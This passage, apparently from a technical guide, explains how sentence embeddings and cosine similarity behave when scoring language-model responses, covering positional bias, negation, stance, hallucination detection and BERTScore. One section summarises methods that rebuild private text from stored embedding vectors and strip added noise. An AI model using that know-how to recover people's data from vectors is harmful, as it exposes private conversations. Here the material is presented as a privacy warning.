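Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a general version. Let C_pair be the average of 1 − cosine over all pairs of sentences in a text, and C_mean the average of 1 − cosine between the pooled vector and each sentence. If all k sentence vectors have length 1 and equal weight, then

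C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) C_pair).

The more varied the sentences, the less the pooled vector resembles them. In the rent example, 9 of the 45 pairs are perpendicular and the rest are identical, so C_pair is 0.2 and C_mean is 1 − √0.82, or about 0.094. This average is small even though the pooled vector barely resembles the recommendation, with a cosine of only 0.11, compared with 0.99 for the background.

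The example illustrates the mechanism but does not predict an actual cosine value, because real token vectors depend on one another. Attention lets a changed recommendation alter the vectors of the other nine sentences, which could lower the cosine. But a reversed sentence shares its subject and most of its words with the original, so its vector is unlikely to point the opposite way, which would raise the cosine.

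Averaging is still a fair approximation. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) rebuilt the vectors of whole texts as weighted sums of their sentences' vectors. The best weights explained 87.6 percent of the variance on average, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers measured the fit on the same data they used to set the weights.

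### The beginning counts for more

Real encoders tend to give more weight to the opening of a text, unlike the rent example, which weights every sentence equally. Lee and colleagues took 200 texts from each of five collections, including biomedical papers, Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. They inserted meaningless placeholder text at the beginning, middle or end and compared the new vector with the original. Inserting or removing text at the start reduced the cosine by up to 12.3 percent more than doing so at the end. Removing half the sentences from the start left a median cosine 10.6 percent lower than removing half from the end.

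The effect depends on how the encoder represents word order. With an insertion a fifth as long as the text, encoders using ALiBi, which adjusts attention according to the distance between tokens, kept an average cosine similarity of 0.981 when the insertion came first and 0.999 when it came last. For encoders using rotary position embeddings, another common method, the figures were 0.819 and 0.968. The gap for rotary encoders is about 15 percent, which exceeds the paper's stated maximum of 12.3 percent, so the direction of the bias is more reliable than its exact size.

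Writers often put their main point first, which could explain part of the bias. Lee and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences and repeated the analysis. Earlier sentences still received more weight, but the correlations between position and weight were small (−0.08 to −0.13).

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) compares the vector of a whole passage with the vectors of its parts. For text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI encoder, the average cosine similarity over 10,000 SQuAD passages was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. On longer educational web texts, the end scored higher than the middle (0.78 against 0.74). The passages kept their original order, so some of the beginning's advantage may come from openings that summarise what follows.

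Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, ruled out that explanation by joining three to six Wikipedia articles in different orders. Whichever article came first was best represented in the combined vector. This happened with both a first-token pooling encoder and a mean pooling encoder, so giving all tokens equal weight at the end does not remove the bias. In the first-token encoder, the pooling token attended more to the early part of the text, which partly explained the bias. In documents that mixed languages, English articles were well represented wherever they appeared, so an answer that switches between English and another language may be scored mainly on its English part.

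Coelho and colleagues traced the bias to contrastive training. Their model showed no preference for the beginning after ordinary language-model training, but developed one when they trained it on pairs of spans from web pages. The preference grew when they trained the model on search data in which the relevant passage tended to come early. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten leading encoders in which the bias was widespread and increased with document length.

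Some encoders are affected more than others. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, text-embedding-3-large's retrieval score fell from 85.2 to 71.1 out of 100 when the answer to a search question moved from the first 100 characters of a passage to beyond the 500th. NV-Embed-v2's score fell only from 93.0 to 90.7.

Language models often open with an apology, a compliment or a restatement of the question. Two responses with the same opening may therefore have a high cosine similarity even if they end with different advice. To measure this effect in a given encoder, the evaluator can move the sentence that gives the advice from the end to the beginning and compare the similarity before and after.

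### Why long responses look alike

The vectors of longer texts tend to have higher cosines with one another. Gao and colleagues argue that changes of subject within a text contribute more to this than length does. They lengthened single sentences in three ways: repeating a sentence up to ten times, joining it to the sentences that followed it, or joining it to random sentences from the same corpus. They then measured the average of 1 − cosine over all pairs of texts.

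On a corpus of scientific abstracts, repeating sentences made the vectors only slightly more alike. Joining random sentences reduced the average distance between vectors about three times as much, and adding the sentences that followed had an effect in between. With repeated sentences, a search query almost always found the same nearest neighbour as before, but with the other two methods it did so only about 70 percent of the time, and less often as the texts grew longer.

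This happens because of the averaging. If each of n sentence vectors is averaged with k others chosen at random, the expected result is αv + (1 − α)μ, where v is the original sentence's vector, μ is the average of the whole collection and α = (n − 1 − k)/((k + 1)(n − 1)). With 100 sentences and nine companions each, α is 90/990, or about 0.09, so on average each text's vector moves most of the way to μ. Averaging a sentence with copies of itself would leave its vector unchanged.

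The experiment separates subject from length more cleanly than real responses would, because real responses don't repeat one sentence ten times. Joining a sentence to nine others also changes what the text says, so some of the changed search results may be correct. Still, a model that covers benefits, risks, costs and alternatives in every answer is likely to produce responses that look alike whatever it recommends. An evaluator who compares it with a terse model should expect higher cosines between its responses for that reason alone.

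The degree of crowding also varies between encoders. Gao and colleagues found that the average cosine distance between single sentences was about 0.8 with all-mpnet, 0.6 with bge-large and 0.2 with e5-large, although the three perform comparably in practice. A typical pair of sentences has a cosine of about 0.2 with all-mpnet and 0.8 with e5-large, so the two encoders need different thresholds for "similar".

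### Choosing an encoder at the end of 2026

Most people choosing an encoder start with the public leaderboard of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which tests encoders on tasks such as search, clustering and classification. *MMTEB* (2025) extended the benchmark to many more languages. Future AGI's *Best Embedding Models in 2026 on the Live MTEB Leaderboard* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists Qwen3-Embedding-8B among the top openly available models in English, with an average of 75.23 in October 2026. It puts Microsoft's harrier-oss-v1-27b first on the multilingual list, at 74.27. Among small encoders, *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026), from the model's developer Jina AI, reports an English score of 71.7 with 677 million parameters.

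Scores from different editions of the benchmark are not comparable. For example, NVIDIA announced a record score of 69.32 for its NV-Embed encoder on an older set of 56 tasks.

Even within one edition, small gaps between encoders' scores mean little. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six encoders on 11 benchmark datasets with about 40 reasonable instructions for each. Any of the six, even the one that normally came last, could come first when it had its best instructions and the others had their worst. In a less extreme comparison, bge-large moved from fifth to third when it used its best instructions and the others kept their defaults. The encoders had at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less sensitive to the choice of instructions.

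An encoder with a high retrieval score may still be insensitive to behaviour. In retrieval tests, an encoder has to find the passage that answers a question among passages that mostly concern something else, so recognising the subject is often enough. A refusal and a helpful answer to the same request share their subject, and the usual tests rarely require an encoder to separate such texts. Qwen3-Embedding-8B has one of the best average scores in English, yet in tests by Deng and colleagues it did little better than chance at telling apart answers that differed in a four-digit number.

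The leaderboard is therefore best used to shortlist encoders that handle the right languages and lengths and have a suitable licence. The evaluator should then test each one on labelled responses from the study's own subject, including pairs that share a topic but differ in the behaviour (the next section describes such tests for negation and truth). These responses should be separate from those used for the final result, or the evaluator may choose the encoder that happens to favour the hoped-for conclusion. Repeating the final analysis with a second encoder, as Qiao and colleagues did for their 32 models, shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of encoder.

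An encoder's size also affects how much storage and computing time it needs. The software developer Simon Willison ran the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding and found that it returns 1,024 numbers per text, compared with 4,096 for the 8-billion version. At four bytes per number, 320,000 responses take up about 1.3 gigabytes with the smaller encoder and 5.2 with the larger. Either fits on a laptop, so computing time is usually the bigger concern.

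### Normalizing vectors and fixing the version

Normalizing a vector means dividing it by its length, so the result has length 1. For example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). After normalization, the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine, and their squared straight-line distance equals 2 − 2cos. Ranking pairs by distance or by cosine then gives the same order, though the orders can differ without normalization. Some encoders return normalized vectors and others don't, so the evaluator should check before choosing a formula.

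The order of averaging and normalizing also matters. Suppose a response is split into two chunks with vectors (10, 0) and (0, 1). Averaging them first gives a vector that points almost entirely along the first chunk, while normalizing each chunk first gives them equal influence. Either choice can be reasonable, but the whole study should use the same one.

Vectors from two versions of an encoder may not be comparable, even if the versions share a name and produce vectors of the same length. The evaluator should record the exact release, the tokenizer, the pooling rule, the prefix, the length limit and the normalization, and keep the original responses so that someone can embed them again. This is easiest if the evaluator can store the encoder's files, because the provider of a hosted encoder may withdraw or change it partway through a study.

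To detect changes in the pipeline, the evaluator can save the vectors of about 50 fixed texts at the start and embed the same texts again with each new batch. The cosine between each new vector and its saved version should be 1, apart from tiny rounding differences. A larger drop means the pipeline has changed, and the evaluator has to find the cause or embed all the responses again before comparing old scores with new ones.

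## What the vector keeps and what the similarity score misses

A property of a response is recoverable if a program can detect it from the response vector alone. It is visible if changing it clearly changes the cosine between two vectors. Every visible property is also recoverable, because a program with the response vector can compute its cosine with the vector of a known reference text. But not every recoverable property is visible, and many disputes about what embeddings can measure come from confusing the two.

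Reversing the advice in the ten-sentence rent example barely changed the cosine, but the advice is still recoverable from the vectors. Dividing the pooled vectors by ten gives 0.9a + 0.1b for the response that recommends withholding the rent and 0.9a − 0.1b for the one that recommends against it. Because a and b are perpendicular, taking the dot product of each vector with b removes the shared 0.9a term and leaves 0.1 and −0.1, so the sign is enough to identify the advice.

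In real responses, other differences would also shift the value along b. If those shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the sign will almost never be wrong, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, it will be right about 84 percent of the time. The evaluator also needs labelled examples to find the direction b.

Subtracting one vector from the other removes the background too, leaving 0.2b. *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings* (Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real encoders behave this way. One of its six criteria takes two sentences that share some content and subtracts the second sentence's vector from the first's. The result should lie closer to the vector of a sentence with only the first sentence's extra content than to the second sentence's vector. Sentence-BERT's vectors did consistently well across the criteria, better than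 those from much larger language models.

### Rebuilding text from a vector

Attempts to reconstruct a text from its vector give the most direct evidence of how much detail the vector retains. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the history of these methods. The best known is vec2text, from *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023). One network turns the vector into a first guess at the text, and the program embeds that guess with the same encoder that produced the original vector. A second network then compares the two vectors and rewrites the guess to bring them closer. The program repeats the embedding and rewriting until the cosine similarity stops improving or it reaches a set limit.

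*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports that the original method's best setting recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly. Elaasar and Lopes trained new versions for three encoders and tested each on 800 texts in each of five categories. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, and the program made at most five corrections. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it reproduced 47.4 percent of health-related prompts word for word (ignoring capital letters), 24.5 percent of general prompts, 14.4 percent of Wikipedia passages and 9.8 percent of code snippets. For GTR-base, an older encoder, the rate for health-related prompts was 14.8 percent.

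These rates are hard to explain unless the vectors contain much of the wording. But some of the success comes from the networks having learned how English sentences usually continue. Many health questions begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", and the study has no baseline in which the networks run without the vector. A failed reconstruction doesn't show that the vector lacks the wording either, because a longer search might have succeeded.

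Elaasar and Lopes did not check whether numbers and names came back correctly, which is the bigger gap for an evaluator. The reconstructions of ordinary prose had average BERTScores above 87 out of 100, but a reconstruction that drops one "not" would still match nearly every other token. The texts were also much shorter than most model responses, and an encoder that preserves the wording of one sentence may not preserve that of a 600-token answer in a vector of the same size.

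Later methods need less access to the system under attack. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs only a small number of leaked vectors and learns a linear map from the target encoder's vectors to those of the attacker's own system. Another method, Zero2Text, needs only the ability to query the encoder, without training or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Some organizations add random noise to stored vectors as a defence, but *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) presents a method that removes much of the noise before rebuilding the text. *ctELM* (2026) cites work that recovered text from BERT's separate token vectors, so the attack does not require pooling.

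Deleting private conversations but keeping their vectors does not make the data anonymous. Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored vectors the same protection as the text they came from.

### Recognizing the model that wrote a response

A vector can also carry information about which language model wrote the response. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes embedding models fine-tuned to predict this. They still worked when the prompts limited the length of the response or asked for plain text without lists or bold type, and their accuracy rose as they received more of the response. Responses that one model produced with different sampling methods were much harder to tell apart.

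Because the embedding models were trained further, this result shows that responses contain a signature but not that an ordinary encoder preserves it. *Deciphering Textual Authenticity* (2024) is closer to an evaluator's situation. It trains small neural networks to sort texts by source, using unmodified vectors from two existing models, Flan-T5-XL and RoBERTa.

Such a signature can make a study of behaviour misleading. Suppose one model wrote 80 percent of the refusals in a labelled set. A classifier could then score well by detecting that model's style, but it would fail on refusals from any other model. The evaluator can check for this by testing the classifier on responses from a model that was left out of the training data.

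### Negation, antonyms and word order

Researchers have tested whether the cosine reflects a change of meaning by making small edits to single sentences. *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared the cosine between a sentence and its paraphrase with the cosine between the same sentence and a version with one word replaced by its antonym. For example, "Fewer than a dozen FBI agents" becomes "More than a dozen FBI agents". The paraphrase should lie closer to the original sentence than the antonym version does.

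For the five older encoders in the study, including Sentence-BERT, the antonym version was usually closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was. Most of the differences (paraphrase cosine minus antonym cosine) were between −0.3 and 0. Of the eight encoders based on large language models, only Llama 2 separated paraphrases from antonym versions to any extent. None of the 13 encoders passed all five of the study's tests, although most scored high on SentEval, a standard benchmark at the time.

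The comparison is hard because a paraphrase changes many words, while an antonym edit changes only one. Some of the "paraphrases" in the source datasets also differed slightly in meaning. But evaluators face the same difficulty, since models reword their answers freely and a single word can reverse the advice.

Tests of negation give similar results. For *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) had a language model write sentences around 1,200 chosen words and then alter those sentences. The table gives the average angle between the vectors of the original sentence and its altered version. An angle of 27.2° corresponds to a cosine of about 0.89, and 42.6° to about 0.74.

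| Change to the sentence | Meaning | Sentence-BERT | SimCSE | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | Kept | 18.1° | 9.4° | 12.9° |
| Paraphrase | Kept | 42.6° | 26.2° | 26.4° |
| One antonym | Changed | 27.2° | 21.0° | 16.8° |
| Added negation | Reversed | 38.5° | 26.8° | 22.8° |
| Scrambled words | Destroyed | 19.5° | 15.0° | 51.9° |

All three encoders placed antonym versions closer to the original than paraphrases. Two of them did the same with negated versions, and for SimCSE, another older sentence encoder, the negation and paraphrase angles were nearly equal. The rows use different sentences, so small gaps between them mean little. For every encoder, the angles in the antonym and negation rows are larger than those in the synonym row, which suggests that reversing the meaning has some effect, though a smaller one than ordinary rewording.

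The encoders differ most in how sensitive they are to word order. Scrambling a sentence barely moved Sentence-BERT's vectors but moved Llama 2's by more than 50 degrees. In ALIGN-SIM, too, most of the encoders based on large language models separated scrambled sentences from paraphrases better than the older encoders did. But a scrambled sentence is usually nonsense, and the broken grammar alone could explain why the vectors moved. These tests provide little evidence about whether an encoder can distinguish two grammatical sentences, such as "the tenant owes the landlord" and "the landlord owes the tenant", which evaluators are more likely to need.

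Training can make an encoder's similarity score much more sensitive to negation. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023), Anschütz, Lozano and Groh further trained the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 on about 62,000 sentence pairs, most of which matched a sentence with its negation or a paraphrase. They tested it on DEMETR, a set of translations with deliberate errors. Before this training, adding a negation lowered the score by 0.14, on a scale where substituting an unrelated translation lowered it by about 1. Afterwards, a negation lowered the score by 0.65.

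The poor result for negation therefore came mostly from the training data, not from a limit on what one vector can express. However, the improvement was narrow. The drop for antonyms grew from 0.07 to 0.24, but the drop for altered numbers grew only from 0.01 to 0.02. The encoder's average on retrieval tests fell from 43.1 to 36.1, though its average on classification tests rose from 65.1 to 70.8. Training an encoder to detect one behaviour may make it worse at other tasks and no better at detecting a different behaviour.

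### Numbers and stance

Tests by Deng and colleagues showed that newer encoders still often miss a changed number, so cosine similarity is not a reliable way to tell whether two responses recommend the same dose, price or date.

Cosine similarity can misjudge whether two responses share a stance, meaning the side they take on a question. "The council should approve the scheme" and "The council should reject the scheme" take opposite stances but differ by only one word, so their cosine similarity is likely to be high. Two responses that both oppose the scheme may have a low cosine similarity if one discusses its cost and the other its noise.

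A toy example with three numbers per vector shows both errors. The first number represents discussion of cost, the second represents discussion of noise, and the third represents stance, with positive values meaning support.

| Response | Vector |
|---|---|
| Supports the scheme because it is cheap | (3, 0, 1) |
| Opposes the scheme because it is expensive | (3, 0, −1) |
| Opposes the scheme because it is noisy | (0, 3, −1) |

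The two responses about cost have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 although they disagree. The two that oppose the scheme have a cosine of only 1/10 = 0.1. An evaluator who grouped responses by cosine would sort them by argument and might mistakenly report the groups as opinions. The third number in each vector still encodes the response's stance, so a classifier could recover the stance from the vector.

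A stance test should therefore vary the argument and the stance separately. The evaluator uses each of several arguments to write responses for and against a proposal, then checks whether pairs that share only a stance have higher cosine similarity than pairs that share only an argument. If they don't, the cosine is measuring what the responses discuss.

### True and false answers

Factual truth is harder to detect, because a false answer can have the right vocabulary, tone and structure. Two recent papers seem to conflict on whether embeddings can detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements by a language model).

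Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested answers that were supposed to follow a source document. The main score, which is higher for more suspicious answers, averages three measures: how far the answer's vector is from the nearest source document, how weakly an entailment model links the answer to the source, and how many of the answer's words have no close match in the source. For most of the benchmarks, Sinha collected several hundred hallucinated answers and set a threshold that about 95 percent of them exceeded. This method, a form of conformal prediction, guarantees roughly the same detection rate on new hallucinations of the same kind, but it doesn't limit how many correct answers also exceed the threshold.

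| Benchmark | Hallucinations flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, answers by several models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval, false answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

The swapped answers were easy to detect because each one belonged to another question. On HaluEval, the average score was 0.332 for hallucinations and 0.302 for correct answers, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.12. To catch 95 percent of the hallucinations, the threshold had to drop to 0.060. If the scores of correct answers follow a bell curve, about 98 percent of them lie above that value and would also be flagged, which is close to the result of 100 percent. Using only the cosine similarity with the source did not help, and neither did switching to OpenAI's larger encoder,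 text-embedding-3-large.

The WikiBio figure is much less certain than the others because 92 percent of its 238 biographies were hallucinations, which leaves about 19 correct ones.

Sinha also had GPT-4o-mini judge the HaluEval answers against the source documents. The judge wrongly flagged only 7 percent of the correct answers, but it missed a third of the hallucinations, catching 67 percent. Sinha estimates that at that lower detection rate, the embedding score would still flag about 78 percent of correct answers, which is worse than the 67 percent expected from flagging answers at random.

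*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) reports almost the opposite result on the same benchmark, HaluEval. Marín ranked answers by their cosine similarity with the question and got an AUROC of 0.941. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Marín compared each answer with the question, whereas Sinha compared it with the source document, which may explain much of the disagreement.

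The high figure probably has little to do with truth. With all-mpnet, the correct and false HaluEval answers to the same question had an average cosine similarity of about 0.10. Gao and colleagues found about 0.2 for typical pairs of sentences with the same encoder, so the answers must have differed in much more than their accuracy. Marín's explanation is that a language model told to write a false answer leaves traces of that instruction in the text.

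To avoid such traces, Marín collected 212 questions in nine subjects, each with a correct answer from an authoritative source and a false one that a non-expert wrote from memory. The two answers to each question were similar in length. Across four encoders, the correct answer had a higher cosine similarity to the question than the false one in 69 to 78 percent of pairs, compared with 88 to 97 percent on HaluEval. An entailment model reached 57.5 percent on the new pairs.

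The comparison's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of error. It was right 56.9 percent of the time in subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming, and 87.8 percent of the time in subjects such as science. Marín gives the example of a wrong explanation of a database command that kept the form and terms of the right one. A wrong account of gene editing borrowed words from protein folding, which moved its vector further from that of the right answer. One person wrote all the false answers, so the rates could differ for other writers and for language models.

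### Why pairs can succeed where a threshold fails

Marín's pairs show that cosines can tend to be higher for correct answers and still be useless with a single threshold. This happens because some questions have higher cosines with all their answers, true or false. Suppose the correct and false answers to a question about boilers have cosines of 0.62 and 0.58 with the question, and those to a question about passports have cosines of 0.85 and 0.81. Choosing the answer with the higher cosine for each question identifies the correct one both times. But a single threshold must be above 0.81 to flag both false answers, so it also flags the correct answer about boilers.

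The same thing happens with larger samples. Suppose the typical cosine varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the correct answer to each question scores higher than the false one by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If these quantities are normally distributed and the two answers' scores vary equally, comparing the answers in pairs identifies the correct one 76 percent of the time. But a single threshold that catches 95 percent of false answers also flags about 90 percent of correct ones.

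The paired comparison starts with two answers to the same question, exactly one of which is correct. Evaluators rarely have such pairs, and someone with only one response to each prompt can't use the comparison.

A false answer can also be closer to the question than the correct one. On TruthfulQA, which pairs the true answers to 817 questions with common misconceptions, Marín found that cosine similarity with the question had an AUROC of 0.365, meaning the false answers tended to be closer. A rule that treats closeness as a sign of truth would therefore do worse than chance on the errors that people find most believable.

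### Is the limit fundamental?

Sinha calls the failure a fundamental property of semantic similarity measures. The experiments support this for the thresholds Sinha tried, but they don't establish it for the vectors themselves. Sinha never trained a classifier on the vectors to separate correct answers from hallucinations, so the difference may still be recoverable from them.

Text reconstruction is a reason to doubt that there is any absolute limit on what can be detected from a vector. If a program can rebuild a short answer word for word from its vector, a judge given the rebuilt text can detect anything it could detect in the original. This argument covers only texts that a program can rebuild exactly, and it is weakest for names and numbers, which many factual errors involve.

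Existing attempts haven't settled whether the vectors encode truth. Marín trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on TruthfulQA vectors and got an AUROC of 0.731. But the true answers in that dataset are longer and more hedged than the false ones, and Marín attributes the result to this difference in style. Marín concludes that geometric methods cannot, in principle, detect false answers like these, but earlier in the paper calls this a working hypothesis and leaves the proof open.

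Zavorhodnii, Dehtiarov and Konovalenko (2025), in *A novel hallucination classification framework*, go further and propose that correct and fabricated answers form separate classes. They compressed the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP, a method for visualizing data, and measured the distances between the centres of the groups. In one set of runs, the centre of the reference answers was 2.9 from the centre of a model's correct answers and 5.9 from the centre of its fabrications. However, groups with distant centres can still overlap heavily, and UMAP does not preserve distances reliably. The researchers also prompted the models to fabricate, so the fabrications may contain the same traces as HaluEval's.

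Truth depends on facts outside the response. With any encoder, "The museum is closed today" has the same vector on days when it is true and days when it is false, so a classifier that receives only that vector can't tell those days apart. It would also need the facts or a source document, as Sinha's judge had.

Sinha also predicts that embedding methods will become less effective as models produce more plausible errors. The evidence is weak because it comes from comparing benchmarks with different tasks and kinds of answer. Within RAGTruth, the share of correct answers flagged was similar for OpenAI (89 percent), Llama 2 (86 percent) and Mistral (88 percent) models.

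An evaluator should not use a cosine threshold to measure factual accuracy. A judge with access to the source did far better in Sinha's test, though it missed a third of the hallucinations.

### A test for any behaviour

Most of these studies used older encoders, and none covers every behaviour an evaluator might want to score. An evaluator can test a newer encoder or another behaviour in a day or two using minimal pairs, which are two responses that differ by a small edit that changes the behaviour. The evaluator takes 100 responses from the study and writes two new versions of each. One version rewords the response but keeps the behaviour, and the other reverses the behaviour with a small edit.

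| Version | Example | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | You should withhold the rent while the boiler is broken. | Withhold |
| Rewording | Until the heating works again, keep your money. | Withhold |
| Small edit | You shouldn't withhold the rent while the boiler is broken. | Pay |

A second person should confirm that each rewording keeps the behaviour and each edit reverses it. The evaluator then embeds all 300 texts and counts how often the original has a higher cosine similarity with the rewording than with the small edit. The wargame study by Shrivastava and colleagues also includes an edit test, which the next section describes.

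Suppose the rewording is closer in 62 of the 100 cases. With p = 0.62, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the true rate is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

which runs from about 0.52 to 0.71. The evaluator can conclude that, for responses and edits like these, reversing the behaviour moves the vector more than rewording does, and that this happens more often than not. The margin over one half may be very small, since the interval begins at 0.52.

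This result doesn't justify using the cosine to decide whether two individual responses agree, because in 38 of the 100 cases the response with the opposite behaviour was closer. Averaging over many responses would help if those 38 failures were scattered at random, but not if most of them involved, for example, the word "not", because the average would then contain the same error. So the evaluator should read the failures before relying on an average.

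An encoder that responded only to wording would score close to 0 out of 100, not 50, because the small edit keeps nearly all the original words. A result of 40 could therefore still mean that the behaviour has a substantial effect on the vector.

The evaluator can add a fourth version with an equally small, harmless change, such as "boiler" to "heater", to separate the effect of the behaviour from the size of the edit. If the behaviour has no effect, the harmless version should be closer to the original than the reversed one in about half the cases, provided the two edits are otherwise comparable. A count well above half would show that the behaviour affects the cosine, even if ordinary rewording often hides the effect.

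The interval assumes that the 100 cases are independent. If they come from only 20 prompts, the true uncertainty is probably larger, so it's better to use one response per prompt. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side of 62 percent would take roughly 360 cases.

When cosine similarity does badly, the evaluator can use the same texts to test whether the behaviour is still recoverable from the vectors. The evaluator trains a classifier on the vectors of other labelled responses, then checks whether it gives the originals and rewordings one label and the reversed edits the other. If it does, the vectors contain information about the behaviour, and the evaluator can score it with the classifier instead. If the classifier also fails, more training examples or another encoder may help, but using a judge that reads the text is often quicker.

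## Scoring pairs of responses for agreement

A pairwise score takes two responses and gives one number for how closely they agree. Evaluators can compare each response with a reference answer, usually written by a person, to measure how close the model came to it. They can also compare replicates with one another to measure how consistent the model is. Comparing replicates requires no reference, but it can't detect errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times is perfectly consistent.

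*Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines a response's consistency as its average similarity to the other responses to the same prompt, and a prompt's consistency as the average over its responses. Suppose responses A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.4. The three responses then score 0.70, 0.65 and 0.45, and the prompt scores 0.60. The response scores show that C is the least similar to the others, which can't be seen from the prompt's score alone.

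### One vector per response

SemScore, the cosine between the vectors of a response and a reference, is the simplest pairwise score. Across 12 models, average SemScore had a Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) of 0.970 with average human ratings, compared with 0.944 for BERTScore. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the newest model tested was the original GPT-4.

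SemScore's lead over BERTScore is very small. In the rankings of twelve models published by Aynetdinov and Akbik, SemScore put 62 of the 66 pairs of models in the same order as the human raters, and BERTScore put 61. When they gave both metrics the same encoder, SemScore with mean pooling had a slightly higher rank correlation than BERTScore (0.870 versus 0.848) and a slightly lower Pearson correlation (0.929 versus 0.944). With first-token pooling, SemScore's rank correlation fell to 0.756, so the pooling rule mattered more than the choice of metric.

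Evaluators without human-written references sometimes use another model's answers instead. The Hugging Face tutorial on SemScore scored models by how similar their answers were to GPT-4's and came close to reproducing a leaderboard based on human votes. This works only while the reference model is better than the models being scored, because a stronger model would lose points for giving different and better answers.

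### Matching tokens with BERTScore

BERTScore skips pooling and compares the token vectors directly. The encoder processes the two texts separately, and the program computes the cosine between every token in one and every token in the other. Each token is then matched with the most similar token in the other text. Here is the calculation for a reference of two tokens and a candidate response of three:

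| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Candidate token 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Best match | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | |

Recall measures how well the candidate covers the reference. It is the average of the best matches for the reference tokens:

R = (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

Precision measures how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference, so it averages the best matches for the candidate tokens:

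P = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.70.

F1 combines the two as

F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 1.19/1.55 ≈ 0.77.

The third candidate token has no close counterpart, which lowers precision but not recall. Adding a correct detail to a response therefore lowers precision, just as adding nonsense does. When the two texts are replicates, neither is the reference. Swapping them exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 is the natural choice for measuring consistency.

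Zhang and colleagues also offer a weighted version in which rare tokens count for more. The weight of a token is −log of the share of reference texts that contain it. If the second reference token had three times the weight of the first, recall would be (0.9 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.825. Weighting can make the score less useful for studying refusals or advice, because "not" is common and would usually get a low weight.

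Even without weighting, one decisive word has little effect on the score. Suppose a response has 20 tokens and a second response is identical except for an added "not", whose best match has a cosine of 0.4. If the other token vectors stayed the same, recall would be 1, precision would be 20.4/21, and F1 would be about 0.985. Attention changes the other vectors, so the real score would be lower, but averaging over tokens still dilutes a reversal of meaning, much as pooling does.

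The encoder computes a vector for each token at every layer, and the score also depends on which layer is used. Zhang and colleagues chose the best layer of each encoder on a set of machine translations, because earlier work had found intermediate layers better for comparing meaning. An evaluator should report the layer along with the encoder.

### Rescaling the score

Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range. On the page for their software, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that with the encoder RoBERTa, good and bad examples get very similar numbers even when the metric ranks them correctly. Their remedy is to pair a million random sentences from the web with other random sentences, average the scores to get a value b, and rescale every score s as

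(s − b)/(1 − b).

In an example from the *bert-score 0.3.13* documentation, rescaling turns an F1 of 0.959 into 0.759, which implies that the baseline b is about 0.83. After rescaling, random pairs average 0 and identical texts still score 1. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so it makes them easier to read but no better at separating agreement from disagreement.

A rescaled score of 0 is typical of two unrelated sentences. Two answers to the same prompt are about the same subject and normally score higher even if they disagree, so a consistency study needs a different baseline, which the next section covers.

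### Inconsistency in a wargame

Shrivastava and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how much a model's military advice varied. They asked each model to advise the US president during a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats were harassing American warships and had fired on a helicopter. Each model had to recommend one or a few courses of action in a short paragraph.

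The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In each simulation, a model answered the same prompt 20 times at temperature 1, which gives 20 × 19/2 = 190 pairs of responses. The inconsistency score is one minus the rescaled F1, averaged over those pairs. Each model went through 20 simulations, which gives 3,800 pairs per model. Every response appears in 19 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the researchers treated each simulation's average as one data point.

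To interpret the scores, they had GPT-4o mini answer the questions in TruthfulQA at several lengths and then edit its own answers. The original and edited texts scored as follows:

| Edit | Example | Mean inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
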